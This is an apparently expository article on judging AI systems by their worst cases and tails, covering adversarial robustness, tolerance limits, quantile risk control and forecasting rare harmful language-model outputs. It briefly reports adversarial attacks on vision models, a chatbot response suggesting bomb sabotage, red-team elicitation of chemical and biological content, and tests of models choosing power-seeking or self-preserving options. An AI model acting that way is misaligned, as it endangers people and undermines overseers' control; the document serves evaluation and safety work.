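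The best image-recognition software the committee cites is right on 97% of a standard set of pictures. The committee compares this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of no more than one in a billion. The software's 3% error rate is 30 million times that limit. The comparison is rough, since most misread pictures would harm nobody, but recognizing thousands of pedestrians correctly doesn't offset the harm when a car hits one.

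An average can also hide the cases that matter most. According to the committee, training tends to lower the overall error rate by trading more errors on rare cases for fewer on common ones. If the rare cases become common, the error rate rises. This often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with different patients, such as military veterans. The average measured at the university no longer applies there, but a limit proved for every kind of patient would still apply.

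The worst case matters more when a system faces adversaries, because they choose their inputs. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, ordinary users will rarely enter it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world by putting stickers on objects. On RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to small malicious changes in images, the best models that the National Academies cite classified little more than 70% of images correctly.

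The tail mean only allows for cases becoming up to 20 times as common, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can make a case a billion times as common. With no cap on the increase, the highest possible mean is the worst case.

Yet the committee does not require a system's worst case to be harmless. It defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and the National Academies state that no system is perfectly safe. Their model of success is commercial aviation, where the worst case is that everyone on board dies, but jets had a fatality risk of only 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

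The committee's demand is better understood as one for a very low failure rate under every operating condition, including rare ones. The committee doesn't expect machine learning to achieve this alone. A car can carry radar that detects what its camera software misses, or slow down when the software's confidence is low. With such safeguards, a component with a terrible worst case can be part of an acceptable system.

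### The case against

Aviation also shows the main weakness of judging by the worst case. Every airliner can crash, so the worst case doesn't distinguish a safe one from a dangerous one. Likewise, when a defect is scored pass-or-fail, with 1 for a failure, a model's worst case is 1 if it fails on even one input. If every available model does, the worst case can't rank them.

The worst case may also be too rare to matter, as Qin and colleagues argued about chips. Guarding against it can make the system worse at its ordinary work. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. In their experiments, such training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 84%.

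Another problem is that a model's properties are hard to prove. For the networks in common use, the computing time for an exact check can grow extremely fast with the network's size. As of the end of 2024, the National Academies' committee found that methods for certifying resistance to attacks covered only narrow classes of change and did not scale to large networks. It is also unclear how to express a requirement such as "recognize every car" mathematically, because nobody has an exact definition of which arrangements of pixels show a car. Engineers therefore rely on testing instead. A rule that required a proof about the model itself would exclude almost every large model, however well it performed.

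These objections are weaker when defects have a natural size, such as money lost, and somebody can limit that size from outside the model. Payment software might let one refund agent lose up to $500 on a request and another up to $50,000. A deployer can rank the two agents by those limits without proving anything about a neural network. The objections are strongest when defects are pass-or-fail and no attacker is present, because the frequency of failure is then usually more useful than the maximum.

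### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed several measures between these extremes, mostly for image classifiers. These measure how a classifier handles small changes to an image, called perturbations, such as noise that alters each pixel's brightness by up to 3% of its range. A worst-case assessment tests whether any permitted change makes the classifier wrong. Testers search for such a change and may miss one, so the accuracy they report is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

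Webb and colleagues instead measure the probability that a random change causes a failure:

failure probability = P(s(X) ≥ 0).

X is a randomly changed image, and s is the classifier's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The failure probability is an ordinary failure rate, with each random change counted as one case. When failures are very rare, the researchers estimate it in stages. They find the share of changes that bring the score part of the way to failure, then the share of those that bring it closer, and so on until failure, and multiply the shares. Eight stages of 10% each give a probability of one in 100 million. On the collision network, this method found failures for all 172 properties that could fail. It typically took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for the 10 billion random inputs.

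They warn that the measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. Failing inputs can exist even when the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

Instead of choosing between the average and the maximum, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a family of measures that connects them:

q-norm = (mean of d^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this is the mean. As q grows, large defects count for more, and the result approaches the maximum. For refund agents A, B and C from the three-system example, the mean is $2 for all three, but with q = 2 the results are $3.61, $5.29 and $31.67. The measure therefore separates B from C, which the tail mean of the worst 5% does not. With q = 10, C's result is about $502, which is hard to use because it is neither the size of an error that C makes nor C's average error. Robey and colleagues object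 that q has no clear relationship to how robust a system is, which makes q difficult to choose.

Experiments by Rice and colleagues show why the choice of measure matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they compared a standard classifier with one trained adversarially, meaning that a program searched for damaging changes and the model learned from them. They measured the defect by log loss. Under random changes, the standard model had the lower mean loss, 0.45 against 0.73. At q = 10, the standard model already had the higher loss, 0.84 against 0.73. When a program searched for damaging changes, the standard model's loss was 18.1 and the adversarially trained model's was 1.4.

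Robey and colleagues use a measure that is easier to explain. An image counts as a success if the classifier is right under at least a chosen share of random changes to it, such as 99%. The measure takes a percentile over the changes to each image and then a failure rate over images. For training, they replace the percentile with the tail mean of the loss, which is easier to minimize. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

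| Training method | Right on unchanged images | Right under at least 99% of random changes | The same, as a share of images right at first | Right under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | about 84% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | about 98% | 47.07% |
| Tail mean | 93.82% | 88.55% | about 94% | 0.71% |

Training on the tail mean gave the best result under random changes and the worst under search. A camera maker concerned about electronic noise might prefer that model, but anyone expecting attackers should not. The search results alone would show little difference between it and the standard model, although it did nine percentage points better under random changes.

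### Newer results on random changes

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022. A larger comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has since challenged the idea that robustness to random changes needs its own training methods. It assessed 229 models on seven image datasets and found that adversarial training generally improved robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose did. On CIFAR-10, a standard model remained correct under 97.64% of small random changes but had 0% accuracy against changes found by search. Adversarial training raised these figures to 99.63% and about 49%.

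That conclusion depends on which images count. PRBench leaves out images that the model got wrong before any change, and describes their inclusion in the earlier code as a likely inconsistency. Among the remaining images, the adversarially trained model gets 98.0% right under at least 99% of changes, compared with 94.9% for the model trained on random noise. But the adversarially trained model got more of the unchanged images wrong, so as a share of all images, the figures are about 82% for adversarial training and 89% for noise training. A user who cares about correct answers needs the second pair of figures, because they count images the model got wrong from the start as failures.

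Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. When the changes were four times as large, the adversarially trained model was still correct for 95% of them, the noise-trained model for 70% and the standard model for 47%.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), combines the two approaches. A program looks for damaging changes, but the model learns less from the most damaging ones. This corrects for the fact that the search finds them far more often than chance would. The method rests on a proved bound that simplifies to

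failure probability ≤ mean loss / smallest loss at which a failure can occur.

The log loss on a wrong answer is at least 0.69, because a classifier that gives the right answer a probability above one half will choose it. A mean loss of 0.07 under random changes therefore guarantees a failure probability of about 10% or less. The guarantee is often loose, and the mean loss has to be estimated from a sample. The researchers report that the method consistently improved robustness to random changes.

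All these probabilities depend on what "random" means. In PRBench, the same standard model stayed right under 62% of changes when the noise was uniform, but only 44% when it followed a bell curve with the same nominal size. Real sensors may produce neither kind. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a set of possible noise distributions and reports the lowest probability of a right answer under any of them. The paper proves that this figure can't be higher than the probability under any one distribution in the set, or lower than the worst-case result.

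In practice, their program searches only among mixtures of bell curves, so it may miss a more damaging distribution. The deployer also has to decide which distributions to include in the set. For a sensor, engineers can narrow the set by measuring the noise. If the set includes distributions that produce the same change every time, as an attacker could, the figure becomes the worst case again.

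## How much testing a claim about the tail needs

If a company tests an agent on 1,000 refunds and then on another 1,000, it will usually measure two slightly different 95th percentiles (p95s). A claim about the agent's p95 in real use therefore has to be stated as a tolerance limit, which has a confidence level as well as a percentile level.

### The largest of 59 cases

The simplest tolerance limit is the largest defect in the test. A random case has a 95% chance of falling at or below the true p95, so the chance that all n cases do is 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise, the largest defect is above the true p95. This gives

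confidence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 58 cases the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. The statistician Samuel Wilks published a method for finding such test sizes in 1941. The method doesn't depend on the shape of the defect distribution, but the cases must be independent random draws from the conditions of use. The table gives the smallest number of cases for which the largest defect is a valid limit.

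| Percentile | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 cases | 90 cases |
| 99th | 299 cases | 459 cases |
| 99.9th | 2,995 cases | 4,603 cases |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra test cases than moving to a higher percentile. A company that starts with 59 cases needs 31 more to raise the confidence level to 99%, but 240 more to make its claim about the 99th percentile at the original confidence level.

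### The 95/95 practice in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers use the 59-case rule to analyze accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. US regulations require them to show "with high probability" that the fuel would stay within safety limits. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper that defends the method, guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats a 95% probability as sufficient. One of the limits is that the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 1,200 °C, as Kloos and Pointner (2016) explain in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*.

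The engineers don't know the exact state of the reactor at the start of an accident, so they run a computer simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. They then compare the hottest result with the limit of 1,200 °C. If it is below the limit, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such accidents would stay below it. They call this a 95/95 claim.

Some critics find the method too cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on distributions with a known p95. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true p95 is 1.645, but the 59-run method gave 2.313, about 41% too high.

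Pál and Makai worry about the opposite problem, that a test can miss violations. They imagined a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which violate a safety limit, and simulated 100 separate tests of it. With 59 runs per test, 55 of the 100 tests found no violation. With 458 runs per test, only one test found none.

Both criticisms are correct. The largest of 59 results is a poor estimate of the p95, and 59 runs are too few to find a 1% hazard reliably. But a 1% hazard doesn't contradict a claim about 95% of cases. Engineers who want to rule it out need the 99th percentile and at least 299 runs. Those who find the limit too cautious can run more simulations, because a larger test lets them use a result below the maximum.

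### When a test finds no failures

The same calculation gives a bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). After 1,000 passes and no failures, it is about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million refunds.

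A single failure raises the bound considerably. Pál and Makai calculate a bound of 4.66% for one failure in 100 cases and 6.16% for two. System C in the three-system example made one $1,001 error in 1,000 refunds, a measured rate of 0.1%. If those refunds are a sample, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that such errors occur on less than about 0.47% of refunds. For failures too rare to appear in any practical test, the company needs assumptions about the shape of the tail.

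### Bounds from ranked results

In a larger test, the company can sort the defects and use one below the maximum. The k-th smallest defect is at or above the true p95 as long as no more than k − 1 cases fall below the true p95. Each case does so with a probability of 95%, so the confidence is a binomial sum:

confidence = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × 0.95ʲ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. If several cases share the same defect, the confidence is at least this high.

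With 1,000 cases, the sum is 94.0% for the 961st smallest error and 95.7% for the 962nd, so the 962nd is the 95% upper bound on the p95. The estimate of the p95 is the 950th. In system B, the 950th smallest error is $1 and the 962nd is $26. With an acceptance limit of $10, B passes if judged by the estimate and fails if judged by the bound.

The test is too small to rule out a true p95 above $10 for B, but it doesn't show that B's p95 is above $10. The bound is at most $10 only if no more than 38 of the 1,000 errors exceed $10, and B had 40. If B's true rate of $26 errors is 4%, B meets the requirement, but its chance of passing depends heavily on the size of the test.

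| Refunds tested | Errors above $10 allowed | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 224 | 96% |

An agent whose true rate of large errors is just over 5% has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test in any of these rows. A small test therefore protects the customer as well as a large one, but many acceptable agents fail it, so a vendor with a good agent has a reason to pay for a larger test.

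If the agent has several limits to meet, the company should count a case as a pass only when the agent meets all of them. Pál and Makai simulated 100 runs with two outputs. Each output broke its own limit in two runs, which supports a claim that at least 93.8% of cases are safe for that output. But the failures occurred in four different runs, so the claim for both outputs together is only that at least 91.1% of cases are safe.

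### Bounding the whole distribution at once

Each rank-based bound covers one percentile. If a company calculates separate bounds for the 95th percentile, the 99th percentile and the tail mean from one test, the chance that at least one is wrong would be higher than 5%. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem by bounding the whole cumulative distribution function F, the share of cases with a defect of each size or less.

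The method has four steps. The first is to choose a rule for how far the true share of cases at or below each ranked result may fall short of the measured share. The true share isn't known, but if there are no ties, it varies randomly from test to test in the same way for every system. In a test of n cases, the true share at or below the i-th smallest result behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

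In the second step, a program uses this fact to set how strict the rule is, so that in 95% of tests none of the shortfalls is larger than the rule allows. The third step turns the rule into a curve. Each ranked defect gets a minimum value for F, and between two defects the curve stays at the lower value. In the last step, the company calculates the mean, any percentile or the tail mean from this curve as if it were the true distribution. In 95% of tests, the curve does not overstate the share of cases at or below any defect size, so all these results are correct upper bounds at the same time.

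The simplest rule, named after the mathematicians Kolmogorov and Smirnov, allows for the true share of errors at or below any amount to be lower than the measured share by the same margin, about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases. In system B, 96% of measured errors are $1 or less and all are $26 or less, so the true shares are at least 92.1% and 96.1%. The bound on the p95 is again $26. The remaining 3.9% of errors could be of any size. If payment software prevents errors above $500, the bound on the tail mean is about $390, although the measured value is $21.

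That bound is so high because the rule ignores how little the true share can vary near the top of the ranking. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of errors are larger than the largest one in the test. Using only this fact, the bound is

20 × (0.003 × $500 + 0.047 × $26) ≈ $54.

Snell and colleagues therefore preferred the Berk–Jones rule, which accounts for the different amount of variation at each rank. They also introduced a truncated version that ignores low ranks, since these don't affect the tail.

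A bound on the tail mean requires a limit on the size of a defect. If B's errors could reach $50,000, the bound would rise from $54 to about $3,000 with the same test results. With no limit, there would be no finite bound, because no test can rule out a tiny chance of an enormous error. A spending limit outside the model therefore makes a claim about the tail mean possible. The p95 bound is $26 in all three cases.

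### Early results for images and chatbots

Snell and colleagues tried the method on MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which a model must name the kinds of object present. The defect, scored from 0 to 1, combined the share of objects the model missed with the share it named wrongly. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times at 95% confidence. The table compares their average bounds with the defects they measured on other photographs. The specialized bounds are the best of the existing methods that target one measure at a time.

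| Measure | Later result | Specialized bound | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Berk–Jones | Truncated Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.142 | 0.088 | not used |
| Single percentile | about 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.287 | 0.179 | not used |
| Tail mean (worst 10%) | about 0.21 | 0.454 | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 |

If a company knows in advance that it will report only the mean, a specialized method gives a much better bound. A method that covers the whole distribution is useful when an auditor or customer may later ask for a different measure. Even the best tail-mean bound was twice the later result, so an acceptable system could easily have failed.

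Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used the same bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. They had 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 test questions. An automated grader scored the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1. They accepted a prompt only if they could be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of its responses would score 0.05 or less. They then picked the most helpful accepted prompt.

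The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke the limit on new questions, while the chosen prompt stayed within it. The two were similarly worded, and both told the chatbot to be friendly or kind. But with the first, the response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb, while with the second, the chatbot refused to answer the same question. The model, Flan-T5-XXL, is now very old, but the method needs only a model's scored responses and works just as well with a current one. Like any percentile limit, this one does not restrict the cases beyond it, here the worst 7.5% of responses.

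### A tighter method from 2026

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter bounds by covering a fixed number of future cases instead of the whole distribution. Suppose a company tests two refunds and finds errors of $1 and $5. These divide the scale into three ranges: up to $1, from $1 to $5, and above $5. If we count only how many errors land in each range, the next two refunds can fall in six ways. All six are equally likely if the cases are independent and there are no ties, so the chance that both new errors are above $5 is one in six.

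For n tested and m future cases, there are (m + n)!/(m! × n!) such arrangements. For each one, a program sets every future defect to the largest value in its range and calculates the tail mean. The 90th percentile of these tail means is a bound with 90% confidence. The number of arrangements is usually enormous, so the program draws a random sample of them. This method also requires a limit on the size of a defect, because the top range needs an upper end.

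Shi and colleagues tested it on images of growths in the gut, MS-COCO photographs and online comments labelled with emotions. The defect was the share of correct labels, or of the growth's area, that the model missed. They used 200 cases to adjust how readily each model gave a label, aiming for 90% confidence that the average defect over the worst 20% of the next 500 cases would be at most 0.4. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often each method met the target and, for MS-COCO, how many labels the model gave per photograph.

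| Method | Met the target: gut images | Met the target: MS-COCO | Met the target: comments | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.8 |
| Large-sample approximation (2025) | 84.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% | not reported |
| Occupancy method | 93.5% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 3.3 |

The older Berk–Jones method was so overcautious that it met the target every time, but it made the model give about twice as many labels as necessary. The 2025 method is reliable only for large tests, and with 200 cases it fell short of the guaranteed 90%. The occupancy method met its guarantee with far fewer unnecessary labels than Berk–Jones. A company that uses a system in batches may also find a claim about the next 500 cases easier to understand than one about an unlimited population.

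### Repeated and related cases

All these methods assume that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions of use. Repeated runs of the same task often break this assumption. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the company has tested only 100 cases and the bound is 3%.

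Most agents fall between these extremes. For a mean or failure rate, a standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same precision:

effective number = n / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ).

Here r is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With 1,000 runs, ten per task and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of runs is about 526. The same formula applies to ten requests from each of 100 users.

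The formula is only a rough guide for the tail, where failures may be more strongly correlated than ordinary results. A safer correction is to give each task or user a single score, such as the worst result or the share of failures, and count each score as one case. Rabanser and colleagues' airline test had 130 runs per agent, more than twice the 59 needed for a 95/95 claim, but only 26 tasks. The largest of 26 independent scores gives an upper limit on the p95 with only 74% confidence. Improving a claim about tasks in general would take more tasks, because more runs would only show how results vary within the same 26.

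Neither correction helps if all the cases share a cause of failure, such as a software update or an outage at the model's provider. A test run on one day samples that cause only once, however many requests it includes.

### Choosing the best of many systems

Testing many systems and keeping the one with the best result also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 agents each have a true failure rate of 5%, and a company tests each on a separate set of 59 cases. Each agent has a 4.8% chance of passing them all, but the chance that at least one does is 63%.

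Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, measured how often this happens when engineers choose a model's settings. In one experiment, the average error on pictures of clothing had to be at most 0.2. The setting with the best test result broke this limit on new pictures in 53% of 100 repetitions. In another, a program that shares out a mobile network's capacity had to keep the average delay within 10 milliseconds. Of 256 versions, the one with the best result exceeded this limit in 66% of repetitions.

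The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For 20 agents and 95% overall confidence, each agent needs a bound with 99.75% confidence. With this correction and a target of 80% confidence, the failures in the two experiments fell to 3% and zero. The correction requires fewer extra cases than one might expect. A company comparing 20 agents needs 117 cases per agent without a failure instead of 59, and one comparing 256 agents needs 167.

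The count has to include every version the company could have chosen, even those it discarded. The correction also assumes that the company settled the list of versions before seeing the results. If engineers look at the failures, improve the agent and test it again on the same cases, no simple count covers all the versions they might have produced, so they need fresh cases to test the final version.

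Stopping a test as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a solution based on betting. The tester starts with a score of 1 and, after each case, multiplies it by

1 − μ × (d − α),

where d is the defect (0 or 1), α is the permitted failure rate and μ is a stake. With α = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the score by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If the true failure rate is above 5%, the score tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every case and accept the system once the score reaches 20. That takes 122 passes in a row, or about 26 more for each failure along the way.

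### Inputs that differ from the test

A larger test won't help if the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Zollo and colleagues developed a correction for changes in the mix of inputs. It requires scored cases from the test and a sample of inputs from actual use, which can be unscored. A program estimates how common each test case is in use relative to the test, then keeps each case with a probability proportional to that estimate. The company calculates its bound from the remaining cases and widens the bound to account for uncertainty in the estimates.

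They tried this on a chatbot, using 40,000 scored responses to ordinary questions and 38,961 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The bound from the ordinary questions put the median toxicity at no more than 0.00078, but the actual value for the hostile questions was 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was almost 19 times the actual value. The experiment covered only the median, and the tail would be harder to bound because it contains fewer cases.

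The correction also discards data. If some kind of case is 20 times as common in use as in the test, the correction keeps at most about one test case in 20. A test of 1,000 cases then shrinks to about 50, too few even for a 95/95 claim. The correction also can't help with inputs that never appeared in the test, or when the same input now produces different defects because a tool or the model has changed. Farzaneh and Simeone list changes between testing and use as an open problem, and Shi and colleagues leave them to future work.

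### Unreliable automated graders

An automated grader lets a company score far more cases than people could. But if it overlooks 40% of failures, scoring a million cases will only give a very precise wrong answer. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a correction that uses a small number of cases scored by both people and the grader:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large set + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the small set.

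Suppose the grader finds failures in 2% of 10,000 cases. On another 500 cases, people find failures in 4% and the grader in 2.5%. Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the grader's 2% gives a corrected failure rate of 3.5%. If a failure means a defect above some limit, the corrected rate also supports a claim about a percentile, in this case that the limit is at about the 96.5th percentile.

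The correction is right on average even when the grader is biased, as long as both sets come from the same conditions and the human scores are accurate. It saves human work only if the grader usually agrees with people. A poor grader makes the result less certain than using the human scores alone, so Farzaneh and Simeone recommend a method that adjusts how much it relies on the grader as evidence comes in.

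In the simulation, 16 of 20 versions of the network program were reliable. With 80 accurately scored cases, the basic correction identified 94% of the reliable versions, compared with 59% without the grader. Real graders will probably help less. The simulated grader's scores were based on the true results, with a small fixed bias for each version, whereas a language model used as a grader may make its worst mistakes on the rare, severe failures that matter most. In that case, 500 random human scores might include only a handful of severe failures, and the company would do better to have people check extra cases that look suspicious. It would then have to weight those cases by their chance of selection, or the corrected rate would be too high.

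## Failures too rare to appear in testing

If an agent fails on one request in a million, a company that handles a million requests should expect one failure on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. A test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including a failure, and its 95th percentile would be the same whether or not the agent had this flaw. By the rule of three, the company would need about three million passes in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in a million.

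People send language models billions of requests a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times. A company can tolerate that rate if the failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is usable instructions for a weapon.

Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. One is to find a pattern in the worst test results and extend it to a larger number of requests. The other is to make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for the increase.

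### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to extend a pattern into the tail. For example, a town with 50 years of river records can use it to estimate how high a wall must be to hold back a flood that comes once in 1,000 years.

Its main result concerns the maximum of many independent cases. Suppose refund errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10. The chance that one error is at most x is 1 − e^(−x/10), so the chance that all n errors are at most x is

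P(maximum ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x/10))ⁿ.

Now write x as 10 × (ln n + z), where z measures how far the maximum lies from 10 × ln n. The expression becomes (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which for large n is very close to

e^(−e^(−z)).

A larger test moves the distribution of the maximum to the right but does not change its shape. Statisticians call this shape the Gumbel distribution.

Many other distributions, including the normal, lead to the same shape. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape after shifting and rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers tails that thin out roughly exponentially, the Fréchet family covers heavy tails such as 1/x², and the Weibull family covers many distributions with a fixed upper limit. The three distributions used earlier to show how the observed maximum grows include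 one example from each family.

For forecasting, the useful fact is what the Gumbel family implies about single cases. Let S(x) be the share of cases with a defect above x. Far enough out, the logarithm of S(x) is approximately a straight line:

log S(x) = ax + b,

where a is negative because larger defects are rarer. For the exponential refund errors, ln S(x) is −x/10. One refund in 1,000 is wrong by more than 10 × ln 1,000, or $69, and one in a million by more than $138. A company could estimate the line from 1,000 refunds and read off the second figure without ever seeing an error that large.

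The forecast depends on assuming the right family of distributions. Suppose the errors instead have a 1/x² tail, so that one refund in 100 is wrong by more than $10 and one in 1,000 by more than $32. On a plot of log probability against error size, a straight line through those two points predicts that one refund in a million will be wrong by more than about $97, but the true figure is $1,000.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest requests

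*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to harmful answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. A test that takes one answer per request records only a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request with a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer and a request with a one-in-a-billion chance will both usually pass the one-answer test, but the first is a warning that failures may appear in deployment.

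They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, one half scores 0.37, and 90% scores 2.25. The scores can be any real number, so a line extended through them can never predict a probability above 1.

Next they rank the requests and take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 requests, these run from the score that about one request in 100 reaches to the score that about one in 1,000 reaches. They fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

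log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast for n requests, they find the score Q that one request in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b) / a.

In the paper, this last line has a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The final step converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line puts the probability of failure at one in a million or higher for one request in 100, and at one in 10,000 or higher for one request in 1,000. These two points give a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

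| Requests handled | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Between one request in 100 and one in 1,000, the probability rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law the researchers report, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The misprinted sign would change the forecast for 100,000 requests from 1.7% to 99.6%. The researchers' published forecasts are accurate, which suggests that the misprint is only in the text.

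### Three kinds of deployment risk

The same line yields three different forecasts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests. The behavior frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted answer when the model answers each of n requests once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

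The mean, the 95th percentile and the maximum can differ widely, as they do for two hypothetical models that each handle 100,000 requests. The first has a one-in-100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to every request. The second is safe on every request except one, to which it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time.

| | Risk spread evenly | Risk in one request |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
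| Behavior frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

The developer of the second model can block the one dangerous request, but blocking a single request would not help the first model, because none of its requests stands out. Jones and colleagues found real cases like the first, in which the aggregate risk was high although no single request had a high probability of causing a failure.

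### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. To avoid the expense of repeated sampling, the researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's word probabilities. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checking them against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

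The log-normal baseline, a simpler method used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary requests determine the shape of the tail.

For worst-query risk, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But a model is unlikely to answer most requests with one exact sentence, so many of these probabilities were tiny. The average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02.

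A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it falsely reassures the developer. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but even a perfect estimate of Q would fall below the actual maximum in about 63% of deployments, because each of a deployment's n requests has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding Q. Compared with that 63%, the method tends to overestimate. The researchers noticed the same tendency in another experiment, where it grew with the length of the forecast.

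The method's advantage over the baseline was largest for behavior frequency, where its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average and the baseline's by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. More data made the baseline's forecasts worse. For aggregate risk, with forecasts for up to 500,000 requests, the method was off by a factor of about 20 on average and the baseline by about 330.

Three smaller experiments came closer to practical use:

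- With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a telltale keyword, instead of measuring the chance of one sentence. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5.
- They also forecast how often a model given various roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. It rose to 14 points, against 18, when no role in the test had made the bad option the likelier one, which is the situation in which a developer would need a forecast.
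- A tester with a fixed budget had to choose between many requests written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold.

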